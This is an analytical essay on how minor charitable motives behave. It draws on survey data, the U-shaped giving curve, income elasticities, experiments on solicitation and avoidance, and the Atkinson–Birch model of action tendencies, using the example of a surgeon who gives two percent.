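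People who skip years also give less, on average, in the years when they do give. Those who gave in one or two years gave $435 in each of those years, those who gave in three to five years gave $577, and the frequent givers gave $1,504. These are different people with different incomes, so the figures don't show that a particular donor fails to make up for skipped years with larger gifts later. Although intermittent giving is common among donors, the frequent givers supplied about 90 percent of the money, if we take the midpoint of each range of years.

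The survey probably makes giving look steadier than it is in some respects. Rooney and colleagues counted giving in six years out of eight as frequent, and their sample was slightly richer and more likely to be married than the population. They also had data for only every second year, so someone who gave only in even-numbered years would have a perfect record. But the 2008–09 recession fell in the middle of the period and may have interrupted some people's giving. A person who gave to her church every week but to a food bank only now and then also counts as an occasional giver here, because the researchers analysed giving to congregations separately.

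Someone who gave in every other survey year would also have the same count, four years out of eight, as someone who gave in every survey year until 2006 and then stopped for good. The first has a minor motive that keeps coming back, while the second may have lost hers. The share of households that gave fell over these years, so some of the apparent switching must be people quitting.

The counts also don't show whether frequent givers gave similar amounts each year. The surgeon could give $4,000 one year and $40 the next and still have a perfect record. The researchers left changes in amounts to future work, so their results show how often people put any money toward a motive, which isn't enough to show that the motive's share is stable over time.

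Donors may stop giving for a time even if they care as much as before. Incomes and families change, people pledge money and never send it, and most people give only when someone asks.

### A steady two percent from unsteady givers

Suppose three households earn $100,000 each. Ann and Bill each give $4,000 every other year, and Dana gives $2,000 every year but likes to support something new.

| Year | Ann | Bill | Dana | Given in total | Malaria clinic receives |
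|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 to the clinic | nothing | $2,000 to a food bank | $6,000 (2%) | $4,000 |
| 2 | nothing | $4,000 to the food bank | $2,000 to the clinic | $6,000 (2%) | $2,000 |
| 3 | $4,000 to the food bank | nothing | $2,000 to a school | $6,000 (2%) | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $4,000 to the school | $2,000 to the food bank | $6,000 (2%) | nothing |

The total is exactly two percent each year, and each household averages two percent over the four years. Only Dana's share is stable from year to year. Bill would be counted as a non-donor in a year 3 survey, and by then the clinic would have lost all its support even though nobody had become less generous. The example exaggerates how much of the money comes from occasional givers, but the same thing can happen on any scale.

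With many donors, the gaps tend to cancel out. Suppose each of a charity's *n* donors flips a coin every year to decide whether to give a fixed amount. The charity's income then typically differs from its average by about 1/√*n* of that average. That is 1 percent with 10,000 donors, 10 percent with 100, and 100 percent with a single donor, who gives either twice the average or nothing. A whole country has so many donors that the coin flips would hardly change the total. A fall like the one in 2022 therefore has to come from something that affects many people at once.

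### When the share survives but the recipient goes unserved

Dana's case is more troubling for the clinic than Ann's. Dana still devotes the same share of her resources to helping people, but the clinic loses her donations. Ann might give to the clinic again after a year off, but Dana now helps other people in need and sees nothing wrong with the change.

Rooney and colleagues found that half of Americans gave to charity in six or more of the eight years, but only a third gave that often to any one purpose. For basic needs, 74 percent gave at least once but only 17 percent gave in six or more years. Giving to a particular organization is probably even less steady, since a donor who moves from one food bank to another still counts as supporting basic needs. The researchers cite figures showing that 50 to 60 percent of an organization's donors do not give to it again the following year.

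The elasticity of substitution explains how a small change can do this. In the last section, σ described how readily the surgeon would trade career spending for charity. She can also trade one charity for another, and there σ may be much higher. Suppose she splits her $4,000 equally between children with malaria and people who need eye surgery, and cares about both equally. Then the eye surgery becomes ten percent cheaper. If her σ between career and charity is 1, she still gives $4,000 in total. With CES preferences between the two charities, the ratio of what she spends on eye surgery to what she spends on malaria becomes:

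(1/0.9)^(σ − 1)

With a σ of 10 between the charities, the children's part falls from $2,000 to about $1,100, and with a σ of 50 it falls to about $23. If the two charities were perfect substitutes, the children would get nothing. In every case, her share for helping strangers is still two percent, and she cares about the children as much as before.

The outcome therefore depends on exactly what the minor motive is. If the surgeon wants to help someone in need, she may switch from the children to anyone who is slightly cheaper to help. If she wants to help these children in particular, paying for someone else's eye surgery is a poor substitute. Her bank statements might look identical under both motives for years, until she had the chance to help someone else for less money.

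Giving to religious congregations may be steadier because the attachment is more specific. Just over half of those who ever gave to a congregation did so in six or more of the eight years, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who ever gave for basic needs. Members usually belong to a particular congregation and would not consider another just as good. But they may also be asked to give every week, and the survey did not record whether they kept giving to the same congregation. Even with loyal donors, religion's share of all donations has fallen for decades, to 23 percent in 2025, according to The NonProfit Times' *Giving USA*. Fortune's article reports that religious giving has grown by only 1.2 percent since 2005 after inflation.

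## What happens to the share given as people grow richer

Economists have argued for decades about whether rich people give a larger share of their income than poor people. They usually plot the share given against income, and call the line the giving curve. Many American studies have found that the curve is U-shaped, with the poor and the rich giving larger shares than people in the middle.

The giving curve compares different people, so it can't show directly what the surgeon would do if she became rich. But it covers a far wider range of incomes than most people pass through in a career.

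### How a few households bend the curve

The left arm of the U, the high share of income given by the poorest, first appeared in tax returns. *Investigating the U-Shaped Charitable Giving Profile Using Register-Based Data* (Benediktson, 2018) traces it to a 1950 book by Frank Emerson Andrews. Andrews found that richer taxpayers gave larger shares from 1922 to 1942. High giving at the bottom began to show up only in 1946, two years after the standard deduction was introduced. Tax returns record gifts only for people who itemize, and 61 percent of taxpayers in the lowest income classes took the standard deduction that year. Those who still itemized were more likely to have large gifts to deduct. When Jencks found a U in tax data in 1987, only 3.1 percent of taxpayers in the lowest bracket itemized.

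Surveys can include people who don't itemize, but a single household with a low income and large savings can greatly raise the average share of income given. Suppose a hundred households each have an income of $10,000. Ninety-nine of them give $150, or 1.5 percent. The last is a retired couple with $3 million in savings, who give $50,000, or 500 percent of their income. The average share is about 6.5 percent, although no household gives close to that.

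Meer and Priday (2020), in *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions*, found an extreme case of this in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the survey that Rooney and colleagues used. Priday's summary for EconoFact, *Are Rich People Really Less Generous* (2020), describes 10,665 households surveyed every other year from 2000 to 2016. Households with incomes up to $11,200 appeared to give more than 33 percent of their income on average, while all the other groups together averaged 1.84 percent. After the researchers dealt with the outliers, the average share ranged only from 1.44 to 2.01 percent across income groups. The poorest group still gave the highest share, probably because it still included some retirees with savings. The next highest share was 1.9 percent, for households earning $160,000 to $200,000, according to The NonProfit Times' *Episode 27*.

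James and Sharpe had reached a similar conclusion in 2007 by a different method. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they used a government survey of household spending and found that about 5 percent of 16,442 households gave at least a tenth of their after-tax income. They called these households "the committed few". When these households were excluded, people at different income levels gave roughly the same share. James estimated that about 40 percent of the low-income people in this group belonged to small, strict religious groups, and that another 40 percent were retirees with substantial assets.

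Leaving out the tithers also makes the result harder to interpret. Removing everyone who gives more than a certain share will flatten almost any curve, because it removes the top of every group. If getting rich made some people start giving 12 percent, this method would exclude them, and income would appear to make little difference. James and Sharpe's result still shows that the U doesn't describe a typical household. Some of the tithers may not be examples of a minor motive, because for a member of a strict congregation, giving may be part of a dominant goal.

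Researchers also disagree about whether to count people who give nothing. Schervish and Havens argued in a series of papers that the U appears only among donors. One of their surveys ignored gifts under $500, which James and Sharpe thought made poor households look less generous than they were. A full-time worker on the minimum wage could give at two and a half times the average national rate and still not count as a donor. But Schervish and Havens were right that non-donors matter. In James and Sharpe's own data, 30 to 40 percent of lower-income households gave, compared with 60 to 70 percent of households with middle or higher incomes. If 35 percent of poor households give 4 percent of their income, and 65 percent of richer households give 2.2 percent, both groups average about 1.4 percent, so the curve can be flat even when poor donors give a larger share of their income than richer donors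 do.

### Rank in the income distribution

*The U-Shaped Charitable-Giving Curve* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers working with a real charity randomly assigned participants to places in an income distribution, showed them where they stood relative to others, and let them give. The people at the bottom and the top gave larger shares than the people in the middle. Because the places were assigned at random, retirees and strict congregations can't explain the difference, which must have come from the places themselves.

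This doesn't contradict Meer and Priday's flat curve, since an effect that is visible in an experiment may be too small to notice among the other differences between real households. But it matters whether other people grow richer too. If everyone's income doubles, the surgeon's rank stays the same, whereas if only hers doubles, she moves up, and her giving may change because of her higher rank as well as her extra money. Duquette and Hargaden, who worked with the United Way of Greater Knoxville, a charity in Tennessee, report that rising inequality reduces giving. If so, we can't predict the share someone gives from her own income alone.

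### Fifty kroner

Someone who gives a fixed amount gives a shrinking share as she gets richer. Benediktson found that fixed amounts were common in Denmark. He matched the records of about 70,000 people who gave to DanChurchAid, a large aid charity, in 2013 with official data on their income and wealth. Of 571,599 donations, 40.93 percent were exactly 50 kroner, or about $9, and another 23.4 percent were exactly 100 kroner. More than a fifth of the donors gave exactly 600 kroner over the year, which is 50 a month.

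The habit was common at every income level. Of the donors with the lowest incomes, 24 percent gave 50 kroner at least twice during the year, compared with 19 percent of those with the highest. Fifty kroner is 0.1 percent of an income of 50,000 kroner and 0.01 percent of an income of 500,000, so the share of income given to the charity fell from 1.24 percent in the lowest income group to 0.16 percent in the highest.

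Even so, richer donors gave more money. Average income in the highest group was about 52 times that in the lowest, and the average donation was about seven times as large, which implies an income elasticity of giving of about 0.5. When Benediktson held wealth, education, age and other characteristics constant, he estimated a lower elasticity of about 0.17.

These records cover donations to only one charity, DanChurchAid. Richer Danes may give to more charities, so the total share of income they give may fall less than it does in these records. The data also leave out everyone who gave DanChurchAid nothing, and including non-donors can flatten a curve, as in the American example. But a Dutch study by Wiepking, which covered giving more broadly, also found that the share fell with income and that people thought about giving in absolute amounts.

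Jencks had suggested that the U comes from two kinds of giving, which he called "paying your dues" and "giving away your surplus". Someone who pays dues gives whatever seems expected, so her share falls as her income rises. Someone who gives away a surplus first pays for the things she cares about more, so her share rises once she can afford them. The same person might do both. The surgeon could give $50 whenever a colleague runs a marathon, whatever her salary, and also leave most of a fortune to the malaria charity.

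### When the same household earns more

Meer and Priday also estimated how a household's giving changes when its own income changes. This is closer to the surgeon's case because it removes lasting differences between households, such as one being more generous than another. They estimate that when a household's income rises from $60,000 to $70,000, or about 17 percent, it becomes 2.2 percentage points more likely to give and gives about 26 percent more. The elasticity is therefore near 1.5.

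An elasticity of 1.5 is hard to reconcile with a flat curve. It implies that households with $300,000 give more than twice the share that households with $60,000 give, but there is no such difference in Meer and Priday's own data.

One likely reason is the treatment of households that give nothing. A rise from $0 to $750 can't be expressed as a percentage. In *Tax Prices and Charitable Giving*, a related paper based on the same survey, Meer and Priday (2019) first estimate whether a household gives, then how much it gives if it does. They combine the two into an effect on the "unconditional log amount given". Zero has no logarithm, so the method has to put some number in its place. Their results for the price of giving add up almost exactly if a household that gives nothing is counted as giving $1.

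On that scale, a household that starts giving $750, the median gift among donors, counts as a 750-fold increase, so a few new donors can raise the combined figure a great deal. If Meer and Priday calculated the 26 percent in the same way, the extra 2.2 percentage points of donors account for roughly 15 of the 26 points. New donors matter much less in actual money. About 56 percent of households in the tax study gave in a typical year, so adding 2.2 percentage points would raise the total by about 4 percent, even if the new donors gave as much as the others.

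The same problem affects their estimate for wealth. When a household's wealth rises from $150,000 to $200,000, it becomes 1.59 percentage points more likely to give, and gives 9.8 percent more. With gifts of zero counted as $1, the new donors would account for the whole 9.8 percent.

The tax study also has an estimate in dollars, which implies that the share falls as income rises. On average, households donate about 45 cents of an additional $100 of income, so a $10,000 raise adds $45. For a household that earns $60,000 and gives 1.8 percent, or $1,080, that is an increase of about 4 percent, and the elasticity is only about 0.26. After the raise, the household gives 1.6 percent of its income, compared with 1.9 percent under the 26 percent increase. The difference looks small after one raise, but it determines whether the share falls or rises.

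Meer and Priday note that the dollar estimate is best read as the response to temporary income, because it compares each household with itself and holds wealth constant. The surgeon might save most of a one-year bonus but change her giving after a permanent promotion. Income differences between households last longer, so the curve can be flat even if giving responds little to temporary income.

Earlier researchers who tried to separate lasting from temporary income reached different results. According to Benediktson's review, Randolph estimated in 1995 that the elasticity was above 1 for lasting income and below 1 for temporary income. Auten, Sieg and Clotfelter used much of the same data and put both below 1. An estimate from 1989 was 0.99, almost exactly a constant share. Clotfelter's earlier work had found elasticities above 1 only in the highest income class. The evidence for ordinary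 incomes seems to me to fit best with an elasticity near 1 for lasting income, but it doesn't show whether the true figure is above or below 1.

### The very rich

Meer and Priday's survey included only two households with incomes above $2 million, even though such households made about 30 percent of all household donations in 2016. For the richest households, they used summary tables of tax returns. Priday (2020), in *Charitable giving*, estimates that giving averaged about 2.3 percent of income for a family making $600,000 and 3.4 percent for one making $4 million. Among households making more than $10 million, 95 percent gave, and the average gift was $2.6 million, or about 8.6 percent of income. Priday warns against generalizing from these rough estimates.

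Taken at face value, they imply an elasticity of about 1.3 between $600,000 and the top group, whose average income must have been around $30 million. Some of this may be the surplus that Jencks described. Some may also be due to tax deductions, which make giving cheaper for people in high tax brackets, or to incomes at the top that jump from year to year. A founder who sells her company might have a $30 million income once in her life and make her largest gift in the same year, so the tables would reflect a year when both her income and her giving were unusual.

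A more serious problem is that income is a poor measure of how much the very rich have. Suppose a founder owns $5 billion of shares and never sells them. Her taxable income is $30 million, and she gives away $2.6 million. That is nearly 9 percent of her income but about 0.05 percent of her wealth.

Benediktson found that wealthier Danish donors tended to give a larger share of their income, and Priday told Philanthropy Daily that the same was true in the American survey. But the richer Danish donors gave this charity a smaller share of their wealth. Those with between about 14,000 and 57,000 kroner of wealth gave an average of 713 kroner, or at least 1.25 percent of it. The richest tenth, with more than 1.7 million kroner, gave an average of 1,767 kroner, or at most about 0.1 percent, which is smaller by a factor of at least twelve.

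Figures on billionaires' giving as a share of wealth are scarcer and older. Nonprofit Quarterly's *In Giving, Are Self-Made Millionaires or America's Poor More Generous* (2013) describes a comparison in which self-made billionaires had given about 6 percent of their wealth and heirs 3.7 percent. If the 6 percent built up over thirty years, it comes to about 0.2 percent of current wealth a year. In Meer and Priday's tax study, the average gift was $1,135 and average household wealth was about $288,000, or 0.4 percent a year. On these rough numbers, billionaires gave a smaller share of their wealth than ordinary households, even if they gave a larger share of their income.

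More recent figures show that wealth can grow much faster than giving. *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard’* (Fore, 2026) reports that billionaire wealth rose 16 percent in 2025, while giving by foundations, which often reflects what billionaires do, rose nearly 3 percent. A person whose wealth and giving grew at those rates would have given a share of wealth about 11 percent smaller than the year before. One year of stock market results is weak evidence, and a billionaire may be waiting to give more later. But if both kept growing at these rates, the share would halve in about six years.

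Musk, whose fortune passed $1 trillion in 2026, says the biggest challenge for his foundation is giving money away in a way that truly helps people. The problem is real, though he has an obvious reason to say so. Two percent of $1 trillion is $20 billion, or about 5 percent of what all individuals in the United States gave in 2025. The surgeon can give $4,000 to an existing clinic, which will know how to use it, but a donor giving $20 billion may have to build the organizations that can spend it. If each extra dollar therefore does less good, even someone who cares only about results may give a smaller share as she gets richer.

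Yearly figures also miss gifts that people leave in their wills. *Patterns of Giving by the Wealthy* compares the estates of wealthy Americans who died in 2007 with their tax returns for the previous five years, and reports that most left nothing to charity. Those who did left, on average, many times what they had given in their last few years, although giving earlier would almost always have reduced their taxes. So a person may give a tiny share of her wealth each year and a large share at death. While alive, she may want to keep control of the money or fear that she will need it. Neither reason applies after she dies, so even a minor motive may lead her to leave charity the money she no longer needs for her main aims.

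### Windfalls

To approximate a sudden gain in wealth, Dwyer and co-authors, in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High*, studied two hundred people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. On average, the recipients used more than $6,400 of the money in ways that helped other people, including almost $1,700 given to charities.

By comparison, Meer and Priday's dollar estimate predicts $45 from a $10,000 rise in income. The people and the circumstances differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly forty to one. The money was a gift from strangers, which may have made the recipients want to pass some of it on. They also had to spend it within three months and answer questions about each purchase, so they could not simply save it. The $6,400 covers much more than charity, including things like family meals, which benefit others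 but are little evidence of concern for strangers.

In a 2015 study, Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy ran dictator games with millionaires, who gave generously to recipients with low incomes. This is evidence against the idea that wealth makes people indifferent to others. It is much weaker evidence about the share of a fortune they would give. Someone with €1 million can give away €100, or 0.01 percent of her wealth, without giving up anything else she wants. The size of the windfall relative to what a person already has probably matters more than whether she is rich.

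### How far the evidence reaches

The income data cover about three and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten), from households with about $10,000 a year to the top group in the tax tables. Wealth covers a wider range, since the median household in Meer and Priday's tax study had about $53,000, and a fortune of $1 trillion is more than seven orders of magnitude larger. But only one man is at the top of that range, and evidence on the share of wealth given is already thin among ordinary billionaires.

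All of this range comes from comparing different people. The worked estimate for a single household covers a raise from $60,000 to $70,000, which is about 0.07 of an order of magnitude. That household would need about 45 raises of the same percentage in a row to become a thousand times richer.

The table shows what would happen to the surgeon's two percent if each elasticity held all the way through a thousandfold increase in income.

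| Evidence | Elasticity | Share after a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same household, dollar estimate | 0.26 | 0.01% |
| Danish donors, across income groups | 0.5 | 0.06% |
| Flat American giving curve | 1 | 2% |
| American tax tables, above $600,000 | 1.3 | 16% |
| Same household, percentage estimate | 1.5 | 63% |

The first and last rows come from the same two researchers and the same survey, yet one share is more than five thousand times the other. Neither is reliable as a forecast. When Meer and Priday extended their income estimates from households earning less than $300,000 to those earning more than $500,000, the predictions were orders of magnitude too large.

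## How far giving depends on being asked and being seen

Suppose the surgeon stops giving once the volunteer no longer comes each December. She may never have cared much about the children and given only to relieve social pressure, or she may care but need a cue to act on it. To find out which, we would have to give her the cue without the pressure, such as a reminder about the clinic and a way to give that nobody would ever know about. If she gives only because of pressure, she will then give nothing.

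### Households that knew a fundraiser was coming

For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), DellaVigna, List and Malmendier sent solicitors to 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. Some solicitors collected for a well-known local children's hospital, and others for an out-of-state centre that studies hurricanes. One group of households had no warning. A second group found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group got the same flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and the solicitors skipped any household that ticked it.

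The warning led fewer people to open the door, although it should have drawn more if people enjoy giving. Without a flyer, 41 percent of households opened the door. The plain flyer lowered that figure by about a tenth, and the flyer with the box lowered it by about a quarter. About one in nine households ticked the box.

The plain flyer hardly changed the number of donors. The box reduced it by 28 percent for the hospital and 40 percent for the hurricane centre. Without the box, about 7 percent of households would have given to the hospital and about 5 percent to the hurricane centre. Nearly all the lost gifts were of $10 or less. This counts against the idea that the flyers made the charities look less worthy, since that should have discouraged larger gifts as well.

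The drop in giving to the hospital is less certain than it sounds. In the raw figures, 7.9 percent of households with the box gave to the hospital, compared with 6.8 percent of households with no warning. The drop appears only after the researchers adjust for who visited and when, which is reasonable because they did not run every version in every period. Even then, the drop is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only when they combine the two charities.

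DellaVigna and his co-authors also fitted a model in which people feel discomfort at giving a solicitor little or nothing. The discomfort shrinks steadily as the gift grows and disappears at $10. They estimated that giving the hospital nothing felt as bad as losing $3.75, and giving the hurricane centre nothing felt as bad as losing $1.44. Each of the first ten dollars given to the hospital thus relieves about 37 cents of discomfort. Refusing a survey felt worse, at an estimated $6.20, which suggests that people dislike turning away someone at the door whatever the request.

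According to the model, about three quarters of households did not care about either charity, and about half of the donors would rather have missed the visit. Some of these reluctant donors would still have given a little without pressure. With the estimates for the hospital, the model implies that about 16 percent of the people who opened the door would give under pressure and about 12 percent would give without it. Without pressure, then, roughly three quarters of the donors and nearly three quarters of the money would remain.

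That may be too optimistic. The researchers estimate that only about a third of households read and remembered the flyer. If half of the donors in that third had opted out, the number of donors would have fallen by about a sixth, but it fell by 28 percent or more. The difference could be due to chance, or pressure may matter more than the model implies.

Anyone who read the flyer could also have given by mail or over the Internet, with no solicitor present. Only one of the 7,668 households did, giving $25, although the model's estimates imply that dozens noticed a flyer, would have given freely to someone at the door, and weren't there to answer it. The researchers fit this into their model by assuming that donors get no satisfaction from giving by mail.

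However, door-to-door gifts made up only about 5 percent of the giving reported in the researchers' survey of 144 people. With answers capped at $1,000, respondents reported giving an average of $26 at the door in the past year, $66 by phone, $115 by mail and $295 through other channels, such as employers and friends. In a summary for Oxford University Press (2012), the researchers conjecture that their findings extend to phone campaigns and charity banquets but explain less about giving by mail.

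### Shoppers who could use another door

People who avoid a door-to-door fundraiser may be avoiding the conversation as much as the request. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (*Avoiding the Ask*, 2017) varied the request itself, working with the Salvation Army, a charity whose volunteers ring bells beside red donation kettles outside American shops before Christmas. Over four weekdays in December 2009, they placed bell ringers at one or both of the main entrances to a supermarket near Boston. In some periods the ringers avoided eye contact and spoke only to thank donors. In others they tried to catch each shopper's eye, wished them a merry Christmas and said "Please give today."

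| Bell ringers | Donors per 23 minutes | Money per 92 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One door, silent | 7.4 | $30 |
| Both doors, silent | 12.4 | $63 |
| One door, asking | 11.5 | $51 |
| Both doors, asking | 19.0 | $91 |

When a ringer at one door asked aloud for donations, 55 percent more people gave and the total raised was 69 percent higher than when the ringer stayed silent, even though traffic through that door was about 33 percent lower. When ringers asked at both doors, traffic was about 25 percent lower. With a single ringer, asking raised the number of gifts from 4.6 to 10.7 per hundred passings. Some of that increase is due to selection, because the shoppers who stayed away were probably less inclined to give.

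The researchers had to infer where the missing shoppers went, because they had not counted people at a third door, around the corner and marked for recycling. They realised only afterwards that shoppers could use it to reach the shop. In 2013 they returned to count traffic on four days without bell ringers, to check whether the periods with requests had fallen at quiet times. Traffic was nearly the same in all the matching periods, which makes avoidance the likely explanation. However, the experiment had only sixteen blocks of time, four for each combination.

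Even a slight dislike of being asked was enough to make shoppers avoid the request. The detour to the third door was about 70 feet, which the researchers value at about 8 cents of a shopper's time. In a later version in Anchorage, Alaska, people avoided the solicitor when the temperature was just above freezing but stopped doing so entirely when it fell to zero Fahrenheit.

The silent ringers provide the more useful evidence about minor motives. Without solicitors, shoppers divided almost equally between the two main doors. If people who wanted to give had looked for a kettle, a ringer at only one door should have collected gifts from both groups. But that ringer had 7.4 donors per session when she was alone and 8.0 when a second ringer stood at the other door, a difference well within chance. The people who would have given at the second door did not walk to the first, so whether they gave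 depended largely on where they had parked.

When the ringers asked for donations, a few people may have sought them out. Under one plausible assumption about who was avoiding the request, these people made up about an eighth of the donors. Most people who avoided the ringers probably would not have given anyway, and wanted to escape the discomfort of saying no.

### Choosing not to know

In laboratory experiments, people avoid learning how their choices affect others, much as they avoid being asked to give. In an experiment reported in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), one player, the dictator, chose between taking $6 and taking $5. When dictators knew that taking $6 would leave the other player with $1 and taking $5 would give the other player $5, 74 percent took the $5. This generosity was cheap, since giving up $1 brought the other player $4 more.

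In a second version, a coin toss had already settled whether the two players' interests conflicted. If they did, the payments were as before, and if not, the $6 option was also better for the other person. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that 44 percent did not click. Among dictators whose interests conflicted with the other person's, only 37 percent made the generous choice, half the earlier share.

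Some people may not have bothered to click, or may have worried about what the experimenters would think. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, addressed both possibilities. Dictators opened one of two folders, so looking took no more effort than not looking, and not even the experimenters could find out what anyone had chosen. Generous choices fell from 78 percent to 22 percent. The sample was very small, though, and these percentages match seven out of nine and two out of nine.

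Larger samples show a weaker effect. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, found that 40 percent of people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could avoid the information than when they received it. A drop of that size from the 74 percent in the original experiment would leave about 58 percent, so nearly four fifths of the generous choices would remain.

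Avoidance also varies with the setting. In the 14 studies for which Grossman and Hua could obtain figures, between 16 and 73 percent of people stayed ignorant. In one experiment, that share fell sharply when people had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fell again when they would see the information unless they declined it. Grossman and Hua also cite null results from Norwegian samples and from some studies of donations, and they note that inattention may explain a sizable part of the ignorance. A person who fails to click because she is not paying attention is not looking for an excuse but, in the terms of the surgeon's example, may have missed the cue.

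### Leaving the game and taking money

According to Andreoni and colleagues, many dictators in laboratory games pay part of their money to leave rather than decide how to divide it, as Dana, Cain and Dawes found in 2006 and Lazear, Malmendier and Weber found in 2012. Suppose a dictator can either divide $10 with another person or leave quietly with $9, in which case the other person gets nothing and never hears about the game. If she cares only about money, she should stay and keep all $10. If she cares at all about the other person, she should stay, keep $9 and give him $1. Neither motive, nor any mixture of the two, explains leaving. But leaving makes sense if she finds it unpleasant to keep everything while someone is hoping for a share.

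An exit option therefore changes who plays the game. In a standard dictator game everyone has to choose, including people who would rather have avoided the choice, and some of them give. In ordinary life such people can avoid it by crossing the street or not answering the phone. This is another reason giving in the laboratory is a poor guide to how much the same people give outside it.

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) studied nearly 200 dictators, varying where the money came from and whether they could take money from the other player as well as give it. Far fewer gave anything when they could also take, which fits Zhang and Ortmann's reanalysis of Engel's meta-study.

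This result is hard to explain by a fixed concern for the other person. A dictator who gives $1 when the least she can do is give nothing could have kept that dollar, so apparently she prefers giving it. Allowing her to take $5 from the other person shouldn't make her keep the dollar, because she could already have kept it. But the new option makes giving nothing a moderate choice, when before it was the meanest one available. If she gave the dollar to avoid seeming mean, she no longer has that reason to give it.

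List also found that many dictators took less than they could, whichever options they had. They may have cared about the other player, or they may have been following a rule against taking what belongs to someone else. A person could follow that rule strictly and never give anything to a stranger.

### Pressure or a missing cue

Andreoni and his co-authors prefer the second reading of the surgeon's behaviour. They argue that being asked stirs empathy, which can lead people to give more than they had planned, and that people who know this about themselves avoid being asked. Avoiding a request is much like hiding the Oreos in the shard theory example. But they acknowledge that DellaVigna's model of social pressure could also explain their results if the pressure is greater when the ringer speaks. The two explanations are hard to separate because the ringer at the supermarket door is the source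 of both the cue and the pressure.

Laboratory experiments can separate generosity from social pressure. In Larson and Capra's experiment, nobody could discover who had been generous, but seven of nine dictators were generous when they knew what their choice would do. Social pressure in the ordinary sense can't explain that. The dictators may have been protecting their opinion of themselves, but that motive would still work without an audience. Generosity dropped when dictators could avoid finding out how their choice affected the other person.

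*Avoiding the Ask* describes earlier work by Andreoni and Rao that supports the same conclusion. Some dictators exchanged written messages with the recipient before deciding. Others only wrote the message they would have sent as the recipient. Both groups gave substantially more than dictators who did neither, and the imagined conversation increased giving as much as the real one. Since nobody had asked the second group for anything, its increase must have come from thinking about the other person's position.

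These experiments favour the second reading, though they don't exclude the first. The loss of small gifts in Chicago suggests that some people give only to escape pressure. One person may also give for both reasons, with a little real concern and a discount of 37 cents on the dollar.

### What survives without an audience

None of these experiments directly measures anonymous, unprompted giving, where someone thinks of a charity without any appeal and sends money that nobody can trace to her. Measuring that would settle how far giving depends on being asked and being seen. Each experiment removes part of the situation, and the table shows roughly how much giving remained.

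| Change in the situation | What remained |
|---|---|
| Refusing a solicitor costs nothing (DellaVigna and colleagues' model, hospital) | 75% of donors |
| Bell ringer stays silent (Andreoni and colleagues) | 65% of donors |
| Dictator can avoid knowing (Dana and colleagues) | 50% of generous choices |
| The same, with no observers (Larson and Capra) | 28% of generous choices |
| The same, using the average drop in Vu and colleagues | 79% of generous choices |
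| No solicitor present, only a flyer (DellaVigna and colleagues) | 1% of donors or fewer |

Excluding the fourth row, which has a tiny sample, the first five rows suggest that between half and four fifths of giving remains when people can refuse more easily but still have the opportunity in front of them. The silent bell ringer was still a kind of audience, so the share that would remain with no social pressure at all may be lower. I would guess about half.

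Almost no giving remains in the last row. That figure is based on a single $25 gift, but it is consistent with the behavior of the shoppers who would put money in a kettle on their way in but would not walk to the next door to find one. This evidence suggests that people would give very little in one-off gifts to a particular charity if nobody mentioned it to them. This dependence on being asked may also explain some of the on-and-off giving in the panel survey.

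People might still give if requests stopped. The Chicago households probably gave to other charities, and DellaVigna and his co-authors caution that these regular gifts are more likely to come from altruism, or from a desire for status, than the gifts their solicitors collected. The surgeon has given to the same clinic for years. If the volunteer sent her a form instead of knocking, and nobody could find out whether she returned it, the evidence suggests roughly even odds that she would still give. If she got neither a visit nor a form, she would probably give nothing that year unless something else reminded her.

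## How a dominant goal suppresses weaker motives or lets them through

While the surgeon is operating or writing a grant application, her wish to help the children has to wait. Some psychologists have described how waiting could help a weak motive like this one, which may grow stronger while she neglects it or become more rewarding to act on. Others have found that pursuing a strong goal pushes weaker ones out of mind, in which case waiting may not help them.

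### How an unsatisfied wish gains strength

In *The Dynamics of Action* (1970), John Atkinson and David Birch treated behaviour as a continuous stream in which a person keeps switching between activities. Each activity has an action tendency, the current strength of her inclination to do it, and she does the activity with the strongest tendency. Revelle (2008) explains in *Cues, Tendencies and Actions* that the theory assumes a wish persists until the person satisfies it and grows only if something prompts it.

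Two numbers determine how a tendency changes. The instigating force, *F*, is how fast prompts strengthen it. The consummatory value, *c*, is how quickly doing the activity weakens it, and Revelle's example is that eating chocolate cake has a higher *c* than eating peanuts. If *T* is the strength of the tendency, then:

change in *T* per hour = *F*, while she is doing something else

change in *T* per hour = *F* − *c*·*T*, while she is doing the activity

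Suppose the surgeon divides her spare hours between career work, with an *F* of 9, and volunteering for the malaria charity, with an *F* of 1. Both have a *c* of 0.1. If she always did whatever had the stronger tendency, she would switch constantly, because the tendency for each activity starts to weaken as soon as she begins it. Atkinson and Birch prevented this by adding a delay before an activity starts to satisfy her. A simpler rule with a similar effect is that she switches only when the other tendency is ten points stronger.

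| Hours since the start | Career tendency | Charity tendency | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 95 | Career work |
| About 10.3 | 95 | 105 | Volunteering |
| About 11.5 | 105 | 95 | Career work |

While she does career work, her wish to volunteer gains one point an hour and her career tendency slowly falls. When she volunteers, the wish drops quickly and the career tendency rises by nine points an hour, so she returns to career work in little more than an hour and the cycle repeats. She spends about ten percent of her time volunteering, although the career tendency grows nine times as fast as the wish to volunteer when each is neglected.

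Atkinson and Birch derived a general result for these shares. Over many cycles, a tendency must lose as much strength as it gains, or it would keep rising or falling. It gains *F* in every hour and loses *c*·*T* only in the hours she spends on the activity. If all the tendencies are at about the same strength when she acts on them, the share of time that activity *i* receives is:

share of time = (*F*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ) / (sum of *F*/*c* over all activities)

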